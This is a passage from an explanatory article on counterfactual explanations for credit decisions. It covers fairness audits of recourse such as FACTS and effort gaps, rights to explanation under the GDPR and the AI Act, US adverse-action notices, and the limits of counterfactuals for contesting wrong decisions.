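Most of the definitions have one version in which each person takes the action that works for them with the least effort, and another in which the whole group takes the same action, as when a company sends a department on a training course. The second version can reveal a bias that the first misses. In the promotion example, some employees of one race mainly need more valuable contracts, while similar employees of the other race mainly need to work more efficiently. Individually, they need equal effort to get promoted, but a course on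 efficiency could get two-thirds of one group promoted and nobody in the other.

FACTS works as follows:

1. Among the people the model refused, find combinations of features that at least 1% of each protected group share, such as "aged 41 to 50 and working in sales". Each combination defines a subgroup.
2. Among the people the model approved, find common combinations and use them as possible actions.
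3. Match each subgroup with actions that change only the features in its description. Apply each action to every member and count how many people in each protected group the model then approves.
4. Score every subgroup under every definition and rank the subgroups by the size of the gap.

Everyone in a subgroup starts with the same values for the features that an action changes, so the action has the same cost for all of them. A poor estimate of that cost therefore affects both protected groups equally.

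Kavouras and colleagues tested FACTS on a logistic regression that predicted high incomes from the Adult census data. Among salespeople aged 41 to 50 with a predicted low income, changing occupation to executive or manager reversed the prediction for 40% of the men. The best action for the women worked for about 7%. Under the definition based on equal cost, this subgroup ranked as the most unfair when an action had to work for 30% of a group. When an action had to work for 70%, the model counted as fair to this subgroup under the same definition, because no action worked for 70% of either sex.

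A threshold can also exaggerate a moderate difference. Among white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and did not live in a family, getting married reversed the prediction for 70.5% of the women. No action reached the 70% threshold for the men, so FACTS gave this subgroup an infinite unfairness score. Under equal effectiveness, the gap was only 11 percentage points, and the subgroup ranked 2,950th. Getting married would be poor advice, but the result shows an auditor how much the model relies on marital status.

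Both subgroups contain between 1% and 2% of the affected men or women, and some of the rankings have more than 10,000 places. Among so many small subgroups, a few will show large gaps by chance. An auditor should therefore check the worst cases on records that the search didn't use.

*FACEGroup* (2024) finds subgroups by building a network of feasible changes and treating people in the same connected part of it as one subpopulation. It then calculates how many shared counterfactuals each subpopulation needs, and how far its members have to move, for all of them to have recourse. In one audit, subpopulations of Black people needed the most counterfactuals and had to move the farthest. Results for the larger groups containing them could have hidden this.

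### How a search can hide or invent a gap

The figures for North and South assume that the auditor knows the smallest sufficient rise for each person. A weaker search would give a different picture:

| What the search returns | North: coverage and average cost | South: coverage and average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest rise for each person | 100%, $10,000 | 100%, $20,000 |
| Only rises of up to $10,000 | 80%, $7,500 | 20%, $10,000 |
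| A rise of $20,000 for everyone | 100%, $20,000 | 80%, $20,000 |

In the second row, the gap in average cost shrinks from $10,000 to $2,500 because the average leaves out four of the five people in the South. In the third row, the gap disappears because the shared action requires most people in the North to do more than they need to. Coverage is still lower in the South in both rows, so an auditor needs to compare coverage as well as cost.

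An auditor could instead include the people without recourse and assign them a maximum cost. If that maximum is $50,000, the averages in the second row become $16,000 and $42,000. The gap is visible again, but its size depends heavily on the maximum the auditor chose.

A search can also report a gap that doesn't exist if it finds larger changes than necessary for one of two groups that the model treats alike. Exact methods prevent this error. Testing the same actions on both groups, as FACTS does, makes it less likely.

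### Comparing people with themselves

In 2022, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed a definition of fair recourse based on causal models. As Kavouras and colleagues describe it, recourse is fair to a person if it would take the same effort had that person belonged to a different protected group.

Suppose applicant A, who needs $10,000 more income, is a woman. A causal model of pay might estimate that a man with the same background would earn $35,000 instead of $30,000. He would score 9 and need only $5,000 more, so recourse is unfair to A by this definition. The causal comparison shows this difference because it includes the effect of sex on income. An auditor who only changed the sex on A's record would find no difference, because the lender's formula doesn't use sex.

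Kavouras and colleagues consider this definition impractical because it requires strong assumptions about causes. In the example, someone has to estimate how A's pay would differ, and another estimate could remove the gap or double it. The result also doesn't establish who should act on it. The lender could adjust its model, but if A's employer underpays women, correcting A's salary would address the cause.

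### Effort gaps in mortgage lending

Fang and colleagues looked for unequal burdens in American mortgage data. They linked records of borrowers' sex to records of repayment, which gave them 9,195 loans from 2018. They then trained a logistic regression to predict repayment and treated everyone with a score below 0.5 as refused. For this kind of model, they define effort as

(threshold − score) / √(Σ wⱼ² / cⱼ)

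Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the model and cⱼ is how hard that feature is to change. Features that a person can't change get a very large cⱼ, so they add almost nothing to the sum. If both of applicant A's features have a cⱼ of 1, A's effort is 2/√5, or about 0.89, which is the straight-line distance to approval.

Women and men in the data had almost the same repayment rate, about 93%, and similar credit scores. Fang and colleagues trained models to satisfy three common fairness criteria, including equal approval rates, but refused women still needed more effort than refused men to get approved. Under equal approval rates, the researchers compared the shares of women and men whose effort was below a given level. The largest difference averaged about 12.5 percentage points over five runs but varied greatly between them, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points.

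They then trained the model with a penalty for the effort gap. At its strongest setting, the penalty cut the gap by about 60%, with little change in accuracy and a modest fall in the lender's risk-adjusted return. A version that also accounted for how one change causes others cut the gap by more than 90%, but made the predictions less accurate and raised the lender's expected losses.

These results have two weaknesses. The data contain only loans that lenders granted, so none of the "refused" borrowers had actually been refused. The measure of effort is also hard to believe in the one case that Fang and colleagues describe in detail. They list five plans for an applicant with an income of $92,000, all of which require a co-borrower. One plan also requires about $7,000 more income and 14 more points on the credit score, while another requires about $99,000 more income and 6 more points. Their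 effort scores are almost the same, at 0.1587 and 0.1602, although the second plan more than doubles the applicant's income. A gap in measured effort may therefore differ a lot from the gap in real difficulty.

Unequal advice can also come from the explanation method instead of the model, as when two almost identical applicants get unrelated suggestions. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by using reinforcement learning to train a program. They reward it when similar people get similar advice, and when its suggestions work equally often for different groups and give those groups the same number of options. They report that in tests on three benchmark datasets, the program made recourse fairer for individuals and groups while keeping suggestions plausible and close to the original data.

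Better advice can't correct an unequal model, however, so the lender has to change its model to reduce the burden in the South. Refused applicants there need $20,000 more income on average, whatever explanation they receive. A program could equalise the average advice for the two districts only by telling people in the North to do more than necessary.

An audit that finds no gap can't certify a model as fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no explanation method applied after training can certify that a model reasons about all groups the same way. They imagine two applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. An audit of recourse would miss this because it examines only people the model refused. An audit that does find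 a gap can still provide evidence of a problem.

### Automated decisions under European data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

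These rules can apply to a company that only calculates credit scores. In December 2023, the European Union's highest court held in a case about SCHUFA, a credit reference agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it (Boardman and Lölfing, *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*).

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. According to the explanation she received, the score gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The explanation also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

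An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision saw no need for further explanation. CK challenged this, and a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and comparable scores from the surrounding months. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the GDPR required the company to disclose.

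The Court confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was reached. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person understands which of their data the organisation used. It must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

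The Court then said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. This gives legal support to the proposal that Wachter and colleagues made in 2017. It doesn't require organisations to provide counterfactuals, because the Court offered this as one possible form of explanation and left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough in CK's case.

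A single counterfactual might not be a sufficient explanation. "With $10,000 more income, you would have been approved" does not tell applicant A that the lender also used savings. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, says that people must be able to understand which data were used and how. A lender would face less legal risk if it listed all the data it used and showed how changes to several of them would have affected the result.

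Such an explanation might reveal a trade secret. Applicant A could gain approval with an income of 4 and savings of 2, or with an income of 3 and savings of 4. Both profiles lie exactly on the approval line, so anyone who knows that the lender's rule is linear can recover it from these two points: 2 × income + savings = 10. Reconstructing a model with more features would take more counterfactuals, but the risk is similar.

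The Court held that trade secrecy does not automatically justify refusing an explanation. An organisation that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

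### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can also cover a decision by a loan officer who consults a score.

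A 2026 change to the Act's timetable makes it unclear when applicants can use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps that date. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose obligations it postponed. The rules that classify credit assessment systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

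As of December 2026, a lender could therefore argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk and that Article 86 gives applicants no enforceable right. An applicant could reply that Article 86 is already in force and refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which the amendment did not separately postpone. Until a court or regulator settles the point, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a request.

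An auditor can't compare burdens by ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the amendment adds an Article 4a that allows providers and users of all AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. The article does not require them to look for bias.

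### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to send a notice with the specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty. The duty comes from the Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew that advice.

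A counterfactual can leave out a principal reason. Suppose the lender subtracts 4 points for a recent bankruptcy. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 2 scores 8 instead of 12 and is refused. No action can remove the bankruptcy, so a method that considers only possible actions will recommend $10,000 more income. The advice is correct, but a notice that listed only income would omit the main reason for the refusal. A notice that listed "recent bankruptcy" and "insufficient income" could meet the duty without saying how much more income the applicant needs.

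Fang and colleagues suggest that applicants might also challenge an unequal burden under the "effects test" in Regulation B, which concerns practices that seem neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without a business need. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing the test, so anyone making this argument has to check which version of the regulation is in force.

The table shows how far a counterfactual explanation would help a lender meet each duty:

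| Duty | What a counterfactual provides | What else the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the logic of an automated decision | An example of how different data would have changed the result | The other data used and how they mattered |
| GDPR: give access to personal data | Only the values mentioned in the explanation | A copy of the person's data |
| GDPR: allow the person to contest the decision | Possible grounds for a challenge | A human who can review the decision |
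| AI Act: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Some of the main elements | An account of how staff used the output |
| US credit law: state the principal reasons | The reasons that appear in the proposed change | Any principal reasons that the person can't change |

A population summary meets none of these duties, because each one concerns a decision about a particular person.

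### Use by lenders

The research shows little about how lenders use counterfactuals in practice. None of the studies described above followed a lender that sent counterfactual explanations to its applicants, or one that used a population summary to decide whether to adopt a model. Lenders may do either without publishing it, since they have commercial reasons to keep their model reviews private.

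In the Austrian case, one company gave a customer, CK, a statement about equal weights and a score that did not match the decision. A counterfactual would have been more informative only if the company had calculated it with the model that led to the refusal, and she could not have checked this herself.

Services such as Credit Karma have offered American consumers a related tool, a simulator that estimates how a change such as paying off a card would affect their credit score. Users can choose which changes to test, but the simulators estimate a general score and can't show whether a particular lender would approve a loan.

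Fang and colleagues recommend that lenders begin by using effort gaps to audit their models. Training a model to reduce the gap requires data on applicants' protected groups, even if the finished model does not use that data, and lenders need legal authority to train with it. Fang and colleagues also advise lenders to present suggested changes as illustrations, not promises. This protects the lender, but the applicant may work for months on the changes and still be refused.

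### Who decides what an applicant should change

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes two philosophical arguments for giving people advice about recourse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people can pursue long-term goals only if they understand how to avoid or reverse decisions that stand in their way. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien argue that recourse gives people real options, as long as the suggested changes are varied enough and people can carry them out.

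Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that the lender decides which options people see. Many changes may lead to approval, so a lender could recommend the one that suits its business. For example, if applicant A could get approved by either earning more or saving more, a lender that also offers savings accounts might mention only saving. The explanation would be true, but A would have no way of knowing that a higher income would also have been enough.

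Barocas and colleagues also point out that a change made for one decision can affect the rest of a person's life. A better-paid job might get an applicant a loan but leave less time to care for a relative. To account for such effects, the lender would have to collect much more information about the applicant. They see a paradox here, because an explanation meant to respect the applicant's independence would require the lender to intrude further into the applicant's life.

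The best reply is to give applicants more control over the search. If an applicant can rule out changes or compare several options, the lender doesn't need to know why they prefer one. An outside auditor could also check whether the lender regularly leaves out easier options. But the lender still chooses the model, so applicants can choose only among changes to the features it uses.

### Challenging a wrong decision

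Advice on how to gain approval is little help to someone the lender should have approved in the first place. Recourse is about changing a future decision, not contesting a past one. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person has enough information to demand that the organisation revoke it, and they argue that counterfactual explanations often give people too little information to do this.

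Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals as a way to find errors, and this works if the explanation includes the incorrect data. But suppose applicant A has an income of 3 and savings of 5, and the lender has recorded savings of 2. With the correct data, A would score 11 and be approved. In the nearest counterfactual, A is approved with an income of 4. A knows that the recorded income of 3 is correct, so the explanation gives A no reason to suspect an error. A might spend a year trying to earn another $10,000 to make up for the lender's mistake.

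Huang and Grote therefore call counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. A copy of the record would reveal the wrong savings figure immediately. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly distinguished the right to check one's data from the right to an explanation, which comes from a different part of Article 15.

Some errors are in the model itself. Huang and Grote mention a well-known case in which health costs were a poor measure of patients' health needs. If a patient is refused extra care because their past costs were low, a counterfactual could correctly show that higher costs would have changed the decision, but not that the model should have predicted something other than costs. Finding such a fault usually takes data on many patients and some expertise, so Huang and Grote hold a model's developers and users responsible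 for showing that it is reliable.

Their remedy for individual decisions is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Applicant A could ask what the model would have decided with savings of 5. The answer, "approved", together with a bank statement, would give A strong grounds for demanding a new decision. People could also test for discrimination by changing only their sex or birthplace, although this would miss discrimination through related features such as postcode.

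The limit on queries protects the lender, because with enough queries people could reconstruct the model or look for ways to game it. But a low limit hurts people who don't know which part of their record is wrong, since they may use up their queries on correct data. A lender could reduce this problem by showing applicants their records first, and by not counting queries that correct an error the applicant can document.
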